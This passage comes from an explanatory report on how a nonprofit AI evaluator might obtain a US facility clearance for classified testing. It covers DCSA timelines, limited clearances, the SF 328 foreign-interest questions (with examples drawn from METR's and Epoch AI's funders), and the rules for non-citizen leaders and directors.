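In 2019, DCSA set up the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center to relieve its regional offices by overseeing organizations of this kind. GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff, and participants in every group said that the center had too few staff, did little to reduce risk and left contractors dissatisfied. The participants work in other offices and may have their own complaints about the center, but GAO also found that DCSA had never comprehensively assessed whether the center worked. A nonprofit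 that chooses the simpler clearance may therefore get less help from the government after receiving it.

An organization that stores classified material on site needs approved containers or rooms, and an AI test would usually also need an approved computer system. The best recent account of the delays is the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), which covers the March 18, 2026 meeting of a government-industry committee that advises on the program. DCSA said there that it took 64 days on average to authorize a classified computer system. Industry members complained that accrediting secure facilities took 12 to 18 months and blamed a backlog at a single accrediting organization. Their complaint seems to concern mainly the specially built rooms for intelligence material, so it may not apply to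 an evaluator that needs only a safe for Secret papers.

Renting classified computer systems may become an alternative to building them. An industry representative told the committee about a pilot program under the 2025 defense authorization act that lets small defense contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems. DCSA described a version that stores no data at the user's site. The minutes do not mention charities that are neither contractors nor universities, so an evaluator would have to check whether it qualifies. It would also have to check whether the provider has the specialized chips that large AI models require.

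### A limited clearance for one project

An agency can ask for a limited clearance that covers a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement or circumstance, which may suit an evaluator with one classified test to run. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency must explain its compelling need and its reason for limiting the clearance, and formally accept the risk. DCSA, or whichever agency has authority over the clearance, may choose not to offer limited clearances.

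Only a government agency can sponsor a limited clearance, so a cleared AI company cannot sponsor one for its evaluator. The clearance covers only the requesting agency's information and ends when the need for that information ends. DCSA will confirm the clearance only to that agency. If a second agency wanted the same nonprofit for a similar test, it would have to make its own request.

The nonprofit must still meet the other eligibility requirements, including those for cleared officials. A limited clearance is therefore narrower than an ordinary one without being clearly easier to get. Its main advantage may be that a cautious agency finds it easier to say yes when it knows exactly what the evaluator will see. (A separate kind of limited clearance exists for organizations whose foreign influence remains unresolved.)

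### How long it takes

No official average time from sponsorship to decision seems to be public. At the March 2026 meeting, DCSA gave figures for personnel clearances and computer systems but none for new facility clearances. An evaluator has to estimate the total from the individual steps.

One limit is the time it takes to investigate key officials. In the ISOO minutes, slides on industry cases from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show that most quarterly figures for a first Secret clearance fell between roughly 140 and 170 days, and most for a first Top Secret clearance between roughly 240 and 290. These figures count only the fastest 90 percent of cases, so some applicants waited longer. DCSA also reported that about 9,000 Secret-level and 3,000 Top Secret-level cases had built up at the final decision stage because investigators had cleared their own backlog and passed the files on. However,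 the official who heads the Defense Department's hearings office told the committee that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably.

Reviewing and mitigating foreign influence can take longer than the investigations. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) cites industry interviewees who said this commonly takes 40 weeks or more. MITRE counts 6,734 companies in the study, but it reached nearly all of them indirectly, through 35 trade bodies and security service providers. The 40-week figure reflects applicants' complaints and is not an official average. Still, a nonprofit with foreign donors and an executive director who has never held a clearance should probably plan for most of a year, and for longer if it needs Top Secret.

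DCSA's workload gives little reason to expect much faster service. GAO reported in April 2026 that the agency oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems. Each of its 329 industrial security field staff has about 38 facilities to cover, on average, and they also handle new applicants. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA recorded 815 security violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities at cleared facilities.

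Its spending on industrial security rose from $102.8 million in fiscal year 2023 to $163.2 million in 2025, and the staff grew by 76 in 2025, to 479. But some of the money went to replacing the online system, and 42 of the new posts were at headquarters, partly to support a legal requirement to vet more organizations. The extra staff may therefore do more reviews of foreign ownership without shortening the wait for a first clearance.

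### The universities' complaint

At the March 2026 meeting, Jane Dinkel, speaking for the industry members who work on entity vetting, urged DCSA to reconsider how it analyzes the structure of academic institutions. According to the ISOO minutes, she said that universities operate differently from commercial companies and should not have to go through a mirror image of the companies' process. Her group's slide asked DCSA to tailor the process to universities. Other nonprofits might have the same problem.

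According to the same slide, DCSA is "aware" of the challenge. The minutes record no direct reply from DCSA and no promise to change the process. But DCSA's representative said that a new handbook for applicants, then in draft, took account of industry's comments and should reduce rejections of sponsorship packages from newcomers. She also acknowledged inconsistencies between DCSA's regions.

The complaint applies less to an AI evaluator than to a university. A university may have thousands of employees, many separate schools and a large board of trustees, while an evaluator may have one office and five directors, which makes it much easier to describe on a form designed for companies. But both have boards without shareholders and receive gifts and grants, so a reviewer used to companies may ask questions that fit neither. A nonprofit can help by sending a short note with its package on who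 appoints the directors, who can remove them and what rights, if any, its donors have.

### The Energy Department's process

The Energy Department uses its own security orders to clear organizations for access to nuclear weapons information. The sponsor may be one of the department's offices or contractors. Contractors run most of the national laboratories, so a laboratory such as Los Alamos could sponsor a nonprofit that it brings in as a subcontractor to help test a model.

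The department's steps resemble DCSA's. The applicant reports its foreign ties on the same SF 328 but files it through the department's own online system. A departmental form describes the contract's security requirements. The department then reviews foreign influence, clears the key management personnel and approves the arrangements for protecting the information. It also distinguishes organizations that keep classified material from those whose staff see it elsewhere.

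The Energy Department calls its personnel clearances L and Q. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an L clearance requires the same tier of investigation as a Secret clearance, and a Q clearance the same tier as Top Secret. But an L clearance does not cover Restricted Data at the Secret level, so a researcher who wants to judge a model's answers about bomb design will usually need a Q. The ISOO slides show 2,741 first-time decisions at the higher level for Energy Department contractors in the last three months of 2025, and 410 at the lower level. These decisions concern individuals, and the slides do not give the time needed to clear an organization.

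A nonprofit that already has a final clearance from DCSA should not have to be cleared again by another agency. The five agencies that hold authority under the program must generally accept one another's clearance decisions about organizations, and a contractor is supposed to report duplicate processing to ISOO. But the Energy Department decides separately on access to Restricted Data, which includes nuclear weapons information, so it can recognize the nonprofit's clearance and still deny it that access.

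### Common reasons for failure

Many applications never start because no one will sponsor them. Industry interviewees told MITRE that agencies are often unwilling to sponsor a company or do not understand how. Agencies also rarely issue DD Form 254, which sets out a contract's security requirements, while organizations are still preparing their bids. This undermines the rule allowing sponsorship at the bidding stage, because the sponsor's case normally depends heavily on the form. Contractors with good relationships at DCSA said they had built them over years, which first-time applicants have not had the chance to do. Rather than begin with DCSA, an evaluator would do better to look for a program office that wants its help with a particular test and offer to draft the justification.

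The Code of Federal Regulations sets no expiry date for a clearance, but DCSA can terminate it, after consulting the agencies involved, once the organization no longer needs classified access. The organization must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. A large contractor usually has other classified contracts to justify its clearance, but an evaluator with a single six-month project does not. If its next project comes a year later, it may need a new sponsor and a new application. A clearance can also become invalid during a contract, for instance because of a security problem. The evaluator then cannot bid for new classified work, and can continue its current work only if the agency agrees.

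Incomplete paperwork is the most avoidable cause of delay. DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (2023) reported that the agency was rejecting 53 percent of sponsorship packages and 70 percent of packages for new or upgraded clearances. The average clearance package went through the process 2.5 times. DCSA wanted to cut both rejection rates to about 15 percent. It has not clearly succeeded, since it was still writing a handbook to reduce rejections three years later.

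Under the 2023 procedures, DCSA returns an incomplete package once, with a list of what is missing and a deadline. If the next version still lacks the same items, DCSA removes it from the queue. The nonprofit can then submit another clearance package without new sponsorship, but a failed sponsorship package requires a new request from the sponsor, which a busy agency may not bother to submit. Extensions are rare, and DCSA must receive the request at least three business days before the deadline. A charity whose board meets once a quarter should therefore collect its directors' details and pass any necessary resolutions before the sponsor files, because it will have 20 days to upload everything.

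## Reporting foreign donors and funders

Every applicant for a facility clearance reports its foreign ties on the SF 328, a certificate with nine yes-or-no questions. A nonprofit without shareholders can address foreign ownership in one sentence. Its grants and donations take more work to report, because donations count as income and almost any foreign grant requires a "yes" answer. Answering "yes" does not disqualify the applicant, and the terms attached to foreign money can matter more than the amount.

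### Which edition applies

The current edition dates from February 2026, according to GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), an entry in the General Services Administration's library of official forms. The security regulation directs applicants to that library in eCFR's *§ 117.5 Information collections*, so its date is the one to follow. (eCFR is the online version of the Code of Federal Regulations.)

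The February revision seems to have changed little of substance. In *FOCI and the SF-328*, written for a job board that serves people with clearances, Jones reports that the revised form has nine questions and the same percentages as the previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). The passages she quotes also match that edition's wording. Her account is secondhand, so an applicant should download the current form and check it against any older guide before signing.

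The May 2025 edition made much larger changes. It replaced a ten-question form from 2018 and added six pages of instructions, some of them specifically for nonprofits, according to Crowell's *New SF-328 Released and Embedded Guidance Seeks More Information Up Front* (2025). A comparison on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, shows that the question on contracts now also covers grants and side letters, and the one on income also covers gifts, tuition and endowments. The threshold for total foreign income fell from 30 to 15 percent, according to *New, More Comprehensive Standard Form (SF) 328 (Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests)*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. A charity that relies on a guide from before 2025 could therefore leave out its grants and use a threshold twice the current one.

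### The nine questions for a charity without shares

The government estimates that the form takes 100 minutes on average. A charity with several foreign grants will probably need much longer, mostly to collect the documents.

| Question | Usual answer for a US charity |
|---|---|
| 1. Does a foreign person own 5 percent or more of the shares, units or committed capital? | No. The charity can explain that nobody owns it |
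| 2. Does the organization own 10 percent or more of a foreign interest? | No, unless it has, for example, a subsidiary in London |
| 3. Do foreign persons sit on the board or hold management positions? | Depends on the citizenship of its leaders |
| 4. Can a foreign person control who sits on the board or in management, or control or direct any decisions or activities? | Depends on the bylaws and the terms of foreign grants |
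| 5. Does it have contracts, grants, agreements or other arrangements with foreign persons? | Yes, if it has any foreign grant |
| 6. Does it have debts, liabilities or obligations to foreign persons? | Often no, but bank loans and repayable grants need checking |
| 7. Did 5 percent or more of its income come from one foreign person, or 15 percent or more from all of them together? | Depends on last year's accounts |
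| 8. Do its managers hold positions with foreign persons, or advise or represent them? | Depends on their outside posts |
| 9. Does anything else indicate possible foreign control or influence? | Usually no, but informal pressure from a funder would belong here |

A charity without shares can still have something close to an owner. Some American nonprofits have a legal "member", often another charity, with the right to elect the board. If a British evaluator set up an American charity and became its only member, the charity might truthfully answer no to question 1, but it would have to answer yes to question 4.

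Question 5 is the broadest, covering grants, suppliers, service providers, academic partnerships, visa sponsorships and exchanges of staff or expertise. The Department of Defense expects an organization to make "all reasonable efforts" to know its business relationships, but not to ask every vendor whether it is foreign. For each relationship with a foreign person, the applicant gives that person's name, address and citizenship or country of registration, the share of income involved, and the nature and length of the relationship.

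An organization with many minor foreign ties can report totals by country instead of describing each tie, if the ties have nothing to do with defense or nuclear matters and bring in under 5 percent of gross income. It must still identify foreign providers of services such as recruiting, accounting, legal advice and computing. An evaluator that uses a London law firm would have to name the firm, however small the bill.

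Nonprofits must also break down foreign "participation/membership" by country, describe any membership levels, and identify foreign persons with special rights or representation. These items suit a trade association better than a research group. An evaluator with no members can say so, but "participation" is undefined and might include visiting fellows or an advisory council. If an outside adviser from a foreign funder attends planning meetings, listing that person would be sensible.

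A charity that has never borrowed abroad may still have to answer yes to Question 6. A loan from an American bank counts if a foreign bank owns or controls the lender. The word "obligations" is broad enough to include a duty to return a grant if the project stops, and perhaps work that the charity still owes under a paid contract. A charity that is unsure can answer yes and explain, for example, that its only obligation is to finish a report.

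### Who counts as a foreign person

The form uses the definition of a foreign person in the Treasury's rules for reviewing foreign investment in American businesses. In FindLaw's copy of the rules, the term covers foreign nationals, foreign governments and foreign entities. It also covers any entity, including an American organization, that any of these controls or could control.

This is wider than the definition of a foreign interest, the term used in the legal test for FOCI. An organization set up under American law is not itself a foreign interest under eCFR's *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions*, even if a foreign citizen controls it. An evaluator that checks its donors only against the security regulation's definition could therefore miss some that it should list on the form.

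#### Permanent residents

A US permanent resident counts as a foreign person on this form and as a foreign interest in the FOCI test. An older edition of the Treasury rules, reproduced by GPO, the government's printer, defines a foreign national as any individual other than a US national. Confusion comes from the term "U.S. person", which includes permanent residents. The form defines that term but doesn't use it in any of its nine questions.

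Evaluators need to ask donors about their citizenship as well as their address. An American living in London is not a foreign person, and neither is a donor with both American and French citizenship.

#### A US foundation endowed by a foreign citizen

The test is who controls the foundation now, not where its money came from. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not anyone uses it. The power can come from board seats, contracts or "other means", so nobody needs to own shares to have it. Important matters include approving the operating budget, appointing senior managers and dissolving the organization.

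If a Norwegian citizen endows a foundation in Delaware and keeps the right to replace its trustees, the foundation is probably a foreign person, and everything it gives to an evaluator counts as foreign income. If she has given up that right and American trustees run the foundation independently, its grants are American. Because the foundation's name and address would be the same in both cases, an evaluator can ask for a short letter stating who appoints and removes the trustees and whether the founder must approve anything.

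#### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor permanently gives the money to that charity and later recommends where it should go. Legally, the evaluator receives its grant from the charity that holds the account. The form does not mention such funds, so it is unclear whether a grant recommended by a foreign donor but made by an American charity counts as foreign income.

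Read literally, question 7 does not cover a foreign donor's money that arrives indirectly. It covers income "from" a foreign person and does not mention indirect routes, whereas questions 1, 2 and 4 expressly cover indirect ownership or power. But the donor may still decide whether another grant arrives next year, which is the sort of influence the government wants to know about. The form also defines an "understanding" as an agreement that can be oral or implied, so if the foreign donor and the evaluator discussed what the money was for, the safer answer to question 5 is yes.

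It is probably best to treat the American charity as the source in question 7, name the foreign donor in the remarks, and give the percentages with the gift counted both as American and as foreign. How the gift is counted can change an answer. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds tests of AI models. Its *Funders* lists a $600,000 gift in January 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, made through a donor-advised fund. That gift is about 6 percent of Epoch AI's listed 2025 gifts with stated amounts, which total just under $10 million.

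The gift would be above the 5 percent line for those donations if the money is counted as Tallinn's and he has no US citizenship. If an American charity held the account and is counted as the source, none of the gift would be foreign. The gift's actual share of Epoch AI's revenue is lower than 6 percent, because Epoch AI also had consulting income, smaller donations and a grant of undisclosed size. About $2 million from those sources would have brought the gift below 5 percent, whether Tallinn or the charity is counted as the source.

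#### Pooled funds abroad

A pooled fund collects money from many donors, and its managers choose the recipients. If the fund is a German organization run from Germany, an evaluator should treat the whole grant as money from one foreign person. *§ 800.220*, CustomsMobile's copy of the Treasury definition, defines an organization set up under foreign law as a foreign entity if its principal place of business is outside the United States.

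An exception covers organizations that can show that US nationals ultimately own most of their equity. A charity has no equity, so the exception probably does not help a pooled fund, even if most of its donors are American. Conversely, a fund run by an American charity is not foreign merely because many Europeans give to it, unless foreign persons control the charity.

#### Regranting programs

In a regranting program, a donor or charity gives individuals a budget to award as they see fit. More than one party could therefore be considered the source of a grant. Epoch AI, for example, lists $200,000 under an individual's name and notes that it was "awarded via Manifund", a platform for such grants.

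An evaluator answering question 7 can again start with the organization that pays it. A foreign citizen does not control an American program just by choosing a few of its grants. The case is harder if a foreign donor gave the program money on the understanding that a particular evaluator would receive it. The evaluator should report that donor, because the program did little more than pass the money on.

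#### Foreign government institutes

A research institute within a foreign government is a foreign person. The older Treasury text from GPO covers national and subnational governments, including their departments, agencies and instrumentalities. This is true even if the institute employs scientists or its government is an American ally, although the reviewer may worry less about an ally's money.

Applicants must add together ownership stakes from the same country, but the instructions on income contain no such rule. If an evaluator receives 3 percent of its income from a British government institute and 3 percent from another British agency, it would be prudent to report the combined 6 percent as well, since one cabinet could direct both.

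The European Union does not clearly fit the definition, because it is neither a national government nor obviously an organization set up under one country's law. But the Treasury's description of a foreign government is not exhaustive, so an applicant that left out an EU contract on this ground would be taking a foolish risk.

### Whether donations count as income

Question 7 has two parts, both about the last fiscal year. The answer to the first is yes if any one foreign person provided 5 percent or more, and the answer to the second is yes if all foreign persons together provided 15 percent or more.

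Donations count because they are part of a nonprofit's revenue. The question covers "total revenue, net income, tuition, gifts, or endowments", but the Department of Defense leaves out the last three items when it restates the question in the instructions. The form also defines a gift as a transfer to an academic institution, so a charity could argue that its donations are not gifts, but they would still count as revenue.

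It is less clear which total a charity should compare a donation with. If a charity has $20 million in revenue, half from gifts and half from contracts, a foreign gift of $600,000 is 3 percent of its revenue but 6 percent of its gifts. DCSA addressed a similar problem in *Responses to FRN Comments*, its answers to public comments on the revised form. When a commenter asked to remove "net income" from the question, DCSA refused because it had worded the question "to capture all permutations" that might create a risk. The safest reading is that a charity should check each measure that applies to it and answer yes if any reaches the threshold.

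A percentage of net income means little for a charity, because net income is roughly the surplus left at the end of the year, which may be tiny or negative. The charity can explain this in the remarks and give the percentages of total revenue and of gifts.

Under ordinary American accounting, a charity usually records all of an unconditional three-year pledge in the year it is made, even though the cash arrives later. A foreign grant could therefore exceed 5 percent in the first year and be absent from the income figures for the next two, while the funder is still paying. The form does not specify whether to count a grant when it is pledged or when it is paid. A charity should use the method in its audited accounts, state it, and list the payments still due.

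Small online donations complicate the 15 percent test because few charities ask a person who gives $50 for proof of citizenship. The note about reasonable efforts is part of question 5, but a reviewer would probably accept a similar approach here. A charity could add a citizenship question to its donation page and describe the donors it could not identify. If those donors gave 1 percent of income and the known foreign share is 8 percent, the total foreign share is at most 9 percent, so the unidentified donors cannot change the answer.

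### A worked budget

A hypothetical evaluator has an income of $20 million. It receives money from a foreign government institute, two unrelated pooled funds abroad and one foreign individual, and the rest from American donors. The last column shows what would happen if American donors gave another $10 million in the same year.

| Source | Amount | Share of $20 million | Share of $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
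| Foreign government institute | $1.4 million | 7.0% | 4.7% |
| First foreign pooled fund | $0.9 million | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Second foreign pooled fund | $0.8 million | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Foreign individual | $0.6 million | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| **All foreign sources** | **$3.7 million** | **18.5%** | **12.3%** |
| Question 7, one source at 5 percent or more | | Yes | No |
| Question 7, total at 15 percent or more | | Yes | No |
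| Question 5, grants and agreements | | Yes | Yes |

The evaluator would need an income of more than $28 million to bring the institute's share below 5 percent, and more than about $24.7 million to bring the total foreign share below 15 percent. The extra donations achieve both without removing any foreign tie. The institute still gives $1.4 million under the same agreement, so the answer to question 5 does not change.

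The extra donations also do not keep the evaluator's foreign income off the form. The Department of Defense requires a breakdown of foreign income for "any response" to question 7, including a no, so the reviewer will still see the institute's name and its 4.7 percent. An evaluator would gain very little by timing its fundraising to stay below the thresholds, and trying might look evasive.

Classifying a single donor differently can also change the result. On the $20 million budget, if the second pooled fund were an American charity under American control, the foreign total would fall to 14.5 percent and the answer to that part of question 7 would change to no. If the two funds instead belonged to one foreign organization, their combined $1.7 million would be 5.7 percent of even the larger budget, and the answer on single sources would again be yes.

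The foreign percentages can rise without any new foreign money. Suppose the evaluator reports its figures for the $30 million year, and the American donors who gave the extra $10 million do not renew. If nothing else changes, the foreign share returns to 18.5 percent the next year. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the calculation every year, not only when a foreign donor appears.

### METR's published funders

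Without amounts, METR's list of supporters is enough to answer question 5, which would be yes, but not question 7. The sources with the clearest foreign connections are these:

| Source | Foreign person? |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Yes, as part of the British government |
| European AI Office | Almost certainly, as part of the European Commission |
| Effektiv Spenden's pooled fund | Yes, if the German organization paid the grant |
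| Longview Philanthropy's pooled fund | Depends on which legal entity paid the grant and who controls it |
| Grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended | Depends on who paid each grant |

The AI Security Institute is METR's partner as well as a funder, so the answer to question 5 would have to describe their joint work, including any sharing of technology, along with the money. The contract with the European AI Office brings in only "a small part" of METR's income, which may or may not be under 5 percent.

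Longview is a London-based grantmaker that advises donors and runs pooled funds. Its grant to METR is foreign income if its British charity paid it, but may not be if an American charity paid it on Longview's advice, for the same reason as with donor-advised funds. METR's finance staff could quickly settle this from the payment records.

METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for "recommendations", and the organization that recommends a grant may not be the one that pays it. Tallinn has been the fund's main backer. A grant he paid directly could count as foreign income, while a grant that an American charity paid on the fund's recommendation would raise the same doubts as one from a donor-advised fund.

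The other donors on the list may not all count as American for the purposes of the form. METR names individuals from the trading firm Jane Street without giving their citizenship, and several private foundations without stating who controls them. These omissions are not suspicious, because a donor list has no reason to include such details, but METR would need them before an officer could sign the form.

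METR cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, so it already needs to know who directed a payment as well as who made it. To prepare for an SF 328, it could ask the same donors about citizenship and control.

Listing amounts would help a good deal, as Epoch AI's more detailed list shows. From January to October 2026, it records $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $26.1 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. The fund gave 2.4 percent of that total, so its foreign share would be under 5 percent even if all its money were foreign. But Epoch AI also lists consulting work for the EU AI Office in 2026 without a price, so an outsider still could not complete question 7.

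To answer question 4, a reviewer would have to read METR's bylaws and grant agreements, because a donor list cannot show whether the AI Security Institute or anyone else has a say in METR's decisions. The public record shows only that METR would have foreign ties to report.

### Why the terms can matter more than the sum

A small contribution with rights attached can give a foreign person more power than a large one without them. The Treasury gives examples of this for companies in the eCFR's text on control. A foreign investor with 7 percent of the voting shares controls a company if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. Another investor, with 13 percent and the right to appoint one of seven directors, does not control the company if its other rights are only ordinary minority protections.

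The same reasoning applies to grants. Suppose one foreign foundation gives an evaluator $2 million and requires only an annual report, while another gives $200,000 and requires its approval for any change of executive director. The smaller grant could give a foreign person a veto over who becomes the official with final authority over the evaluator's classified work. The evaluator should answer yes to question 4 because of that grant, even if the foundation has never used its veto.

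A board seat deserves similar attention, since influence over the appointment of a single director can be enough for FOCI. If a foreign funder has the right to nominate a director and chooses an American citizen, the charity could answer no to question 3, on foreign directors, but would still have to disclose the funder's right under question 4. A funder's employee who joins the board may also have to be reported under question 8, whatever their citizenship.

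Question 4 covers the power to control or direct "any decisions or activities" of the organization, with no clear lower limit. Read literally, this could include nearly every restricted grant from a foreign funder. A grant that must pay for research on biological risks, for example, lets the funder direct an activity. A more plausible reading covers a continuing right to approve staff, budgets, research plans or publications, but not a purpose that both sides fix in advance. The instructions do not make that distinction, so a cautious charity would attach its restricted grants and explain why it answered no.

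Reporting duties can also cause problems when a grant agreement gives a foreign government the right to inspect all records of a project it funds. The clause is harmless while the project is unclassified. But if the same team later used its methods in a classified test, the clause could appear to entitle the foreign government to records it must not see. A clause limited to the grant's financial records would raise fewer concerns for the reviewer.

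Editorial control is a common concern for evaluators, even apart from foreign-influence rules. Epoch AI asks before accepting a partner whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". If a grant agreement guarantees this independence, the evaluator can also cite the clause as evidence that a foreign funder does not direct its conclusions.

A foreign funder can have influence that does not appear in any agreement. A foreign institute that provides 40 percent of a charity's income and decides each autumn whether to renew has considerable power, because the charity's managers will hesitate to offend it and may do so even if it requests nothing. A three-year grant with no right of early termination gives the funder less leverage than three one-year grants for the same total. The form defines influence broadly enough to include efforts that affect an organization's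 "decision-making" or its "responsiveness", and question 9 is the place to disclose such pressure if no earlier answer covers it.

### What follows from a yes, a false answer or a late one

An applicant that answers yes must explain and document the tie. The answer also leads to a review of foreign influence, but Jones points out that many cleared companies have foreign shareholders. A charity that has four foreign grants and clearly explains each may be in a better position than one that answers no and then has to explain a side letter it forgot.

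The signer must have the authority to bind the organization, and a witness must personally watch the signing. The signer certifies that the entries are complete and correct "to the best of my knowledge and belief". This wording protects a signer who makes an honest mistake after a proper check, but it gives much less protection to an executive director who chose not to ask where the money came from.

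An organization can lose its clearance, or be denied one, because of omissions, half-truths or unanswered questions. Knowingly making a false statement is also a federal crime, normally punishable by up to five years in prison. If a question on the form is ambiguous, the organization should explain in the remarks how it interpreted it. Its judgment about a donor-advised fund, for example, would then be hard to portray as concealment, even if DCSA disagreed with it.

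A charity's correct answers can also become wrong after it applies. To keep its clearance, the charity must submit a revised form when the rules require one. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that organizations reporting changed conditions must also use the new edition of the form. The Department of Defense requires a complete explanation of any "material change" in foreign influence since the last submission. The form does not define "material" or give a deadline, but refers to separate government requirements.

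For a charity, the most likely changes are a large new foreign grant, a new right for a foreign funder to approve or appoint someone, and a foreign takeover of a donor or lender. The people who negotiate grants may not realize that these changes affect the clearance. They should show any foreign agreement to the facility security officer before anyone signs it, while an awkward clause is still easy to remove.

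Some donors will object to having their details on a government form. A completed SF 328 is controlled unclassified information. If the applicant submits it in confidence and marks it accordingly, the government will use the available exemptions to withhold it from freedom-of-information requests. A foreign donor can therefore remain anonymous to the public, but not to the government. If the donor will not accept that, the evaluator may have to give up either the gift or the clearance.

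## Foreign-born leaders, directors and staff

Eligibility for a clearance depends on a person's citizenship and current foreign ties, not their place of birth. A chief executive who was born in India and became an American citizen last year can lead a cleared organization if the government clears her, but a green card holder who has lived in Boston since childhood can't, except in rare cases. The rules for most other posts are more flexible, and a board can often keep its non-citizen directors by formally excluding them from classified information.

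### What each status means

A naturalized citizen is eligible for the same posts as a citizen by birth. The Code of Federal Regulations requires anyone who claims US citizenship to show the employer original or certified proof before applying for a personnel clearance. A naturalization certificate or a US passport, even an expired one, is acceptable.

A dual citizen also counts as a US citizen for every position. The person's background investigation covers the other citizenship, but that citizenship does not make them a foreign interest when the government reviews the organization.

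Permanent residents and visa holders are foreign interests and cannot get personnel clearances. *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), the Department of Defense manual for officials who process facility clearances, limits eligibility to US citizens. Permanent residence still has practical advantages, because it usually leads to citizenship after five years, or three for someone married to a citizen, and avoids the deemed-export problem that can arise with a visa holder.

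| Post | US citizen, including naturalized and dual citizens | Permanent resident or visa holder |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes, with a clearance | No, apart from a narrow exception |
| Board chair | Yes, with a clearance | No, under the Defense Department's manual |
| Ordinary director | Yes, often without a clearance | Yes, if the board excludes them from classified information |
| Facility security officer or insider threat official | Yes, with a clearance | No |
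| Researcher on classified work | Yes, with a clearance | Only with a limited access authorization |
| Researcher on unclassified work | Yes | Yes |

### The posts that need a cleared citizen

The chief executive of a charity is normally its senior management official, one of the security officials who must be cleared US citizens under the Code of Federal Regulations. An evaluator with a non-citizen chief executive can name its American head of operations instead only if that person actually runs the organization. The rule requires an employee with "ultimate authority over the facility's operations", so a head of operations whom the chief executive can overrule does not qualify. The senior management official also cannot delegate accountability to a subordinate.

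Under the manual, the Department of Defense requires the chair of a corporation's board to hold a clearance at the same level as the organization's. If the bylaws rotate the position among the directors, every director who could fill it also needs a clearance. Of these directors, only the current chair must be cleared before the organization receives its own clearance. The manual has no separate entry for charities. DCSA would probably treat an incorporated charity as a corporation, but it might apply part of the entry for universities, which also covers board members who could serve as temporary chair. A charity with a non-citizen vice-chair should therefore check who presides when the chair is away.

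The exception for chief executives applies to organizations under foreign influence that are unable or unwilling to reduce it. The government can give such an organization a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract. Under that clearance, the Code of Federal Regulations lets key management personnel other than the facility security officer be citizens of the country the influence comes from. The United States must normally have an industrial security agreement with that country and must obtain security assurances from it about those personnel. An agency must also state that the contractor needs access to classified information to perform the contract.

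This exception suits the American subsidiary of a British defense company better than a charity. If an evaluator's chief executive is Canadian and its influential donors are German, it is unclear which country the influence comes from.

### Excluding other officers and directors

All of an organization's officers and directors belong on its list of key management personnel, whether or not they need a clearance, according to a 2018 presentation by the Defense Security Service (now DCSA). DCSA then decides which ones it must clear. The board can exclude the others by a formal resolution, and the Defense Security Service's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2021) includes a sample resolution.

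The Code of Federal Regulations prescribes the wording of the resolution, which gives the person's name and position. It states that the person will not need or have access to any classified information disclosed to the organization, and that the organization can effectively keep it from them. It also states that the person "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" how the organization carries out classified contracts. The board records the resolution and sends a copy to DCSA. Another version excludes someone only from higher levels of classified information. For example, it can exclude a director with a Secret clearance from Top Secret information in an organization cleared for Top Secret.

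The model wording in the Department of Defense's manual omits the statement about the person's position, so a charity that copies it may have to vote again. The manual confirms that an organization with foreign directors or officers can get a clearance if the board excludes them and the overall foreign influence is acceptable. In her article on the SF 328, Jones answers "Generally no" to whether a non-citizen can be an officer of a cleared company. That answer is too discouraging, and she goes on to say that exclusion can let a foreign executive keep their position.

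American directors are often excluded from classified information too, because most of them do not need to see it. An excluded director can still vote on salaries, fundraising and unclassified research, but cannot read a classified test report, even if the board is debating whether the project was worth doing. If only the chair has a clearance, the rest of the board has to rely on the chair's judgment about the classified work.

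The resolution does not settle the separate question of foreign influence, because a non-citizen director still has a vote, although one ordinary vote in seven carries little power.

#### When exclusion fails

Exclusion does not work when the person runs the classified work. Suppose an evaluator's research director is a visa holder who chooses the staff for each project, approves the test methods and edits the final reports. The board could keep classified documents from him, but it could not truthfully state that his position gives him no way to harm the classified contract, because he could move the best engineer off it or insist on a weak method.

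The evaluator could give a cleared colleague full authority over the classified project, including its staff and budget, and leave the research director in charge of everything else. But if the colleague still depends on the director for promotion and computing time, DCSA may conclude that the director has kept his influence.

Such a person may also have to be listed on the SF 328. Question 3 covers management positions, which the Department of Defense defines to include "managers" as well as officers and directors. For each foreign person, the evaluator reports the role, citizenship, immigration status and clearance or exclusion status. It must also disclose earlier professional, academic or family ties between that person and the organization's other managers or owners. This disclosure could be long in a small field like AI safety, where many people have studied or worked together.

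### How the government weighs foreign ties

The government individually assesses US citizens who need clearances, and for a naturalized citizen, foreign ties are often the hardest part. Federal regulations require the government to apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4, a set of national guidelines that took effect in 2017 and cover subjects such as foreign ties, debt, drug use and criminal conduct. The government considers the whole person but resolves any doubt in favor of national security.

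The allegiance guideline covers acts such as espionage, sabotage and support for the violent overthrow of the government. Affection for a country of birth is not enough to raise a concern under it.

The guideline on foreign influence causes more difficulty for people with relatives abroad. Under it, the government considers whether a foreign contact or interest could divide a person's loyalties or expose them to pressure. The country matters a great deal, especially whether its government is known to target Americans to obtain secrets. An engineer who phones her parents in Toronto every week will normally have less to explain than one who phones his parents in Beijing just as often. Relatives who work for a foreign government or its military add to the concern. Rare and casual contact can count in the applicant's favor, as can deep and long-standing ties to the United States.

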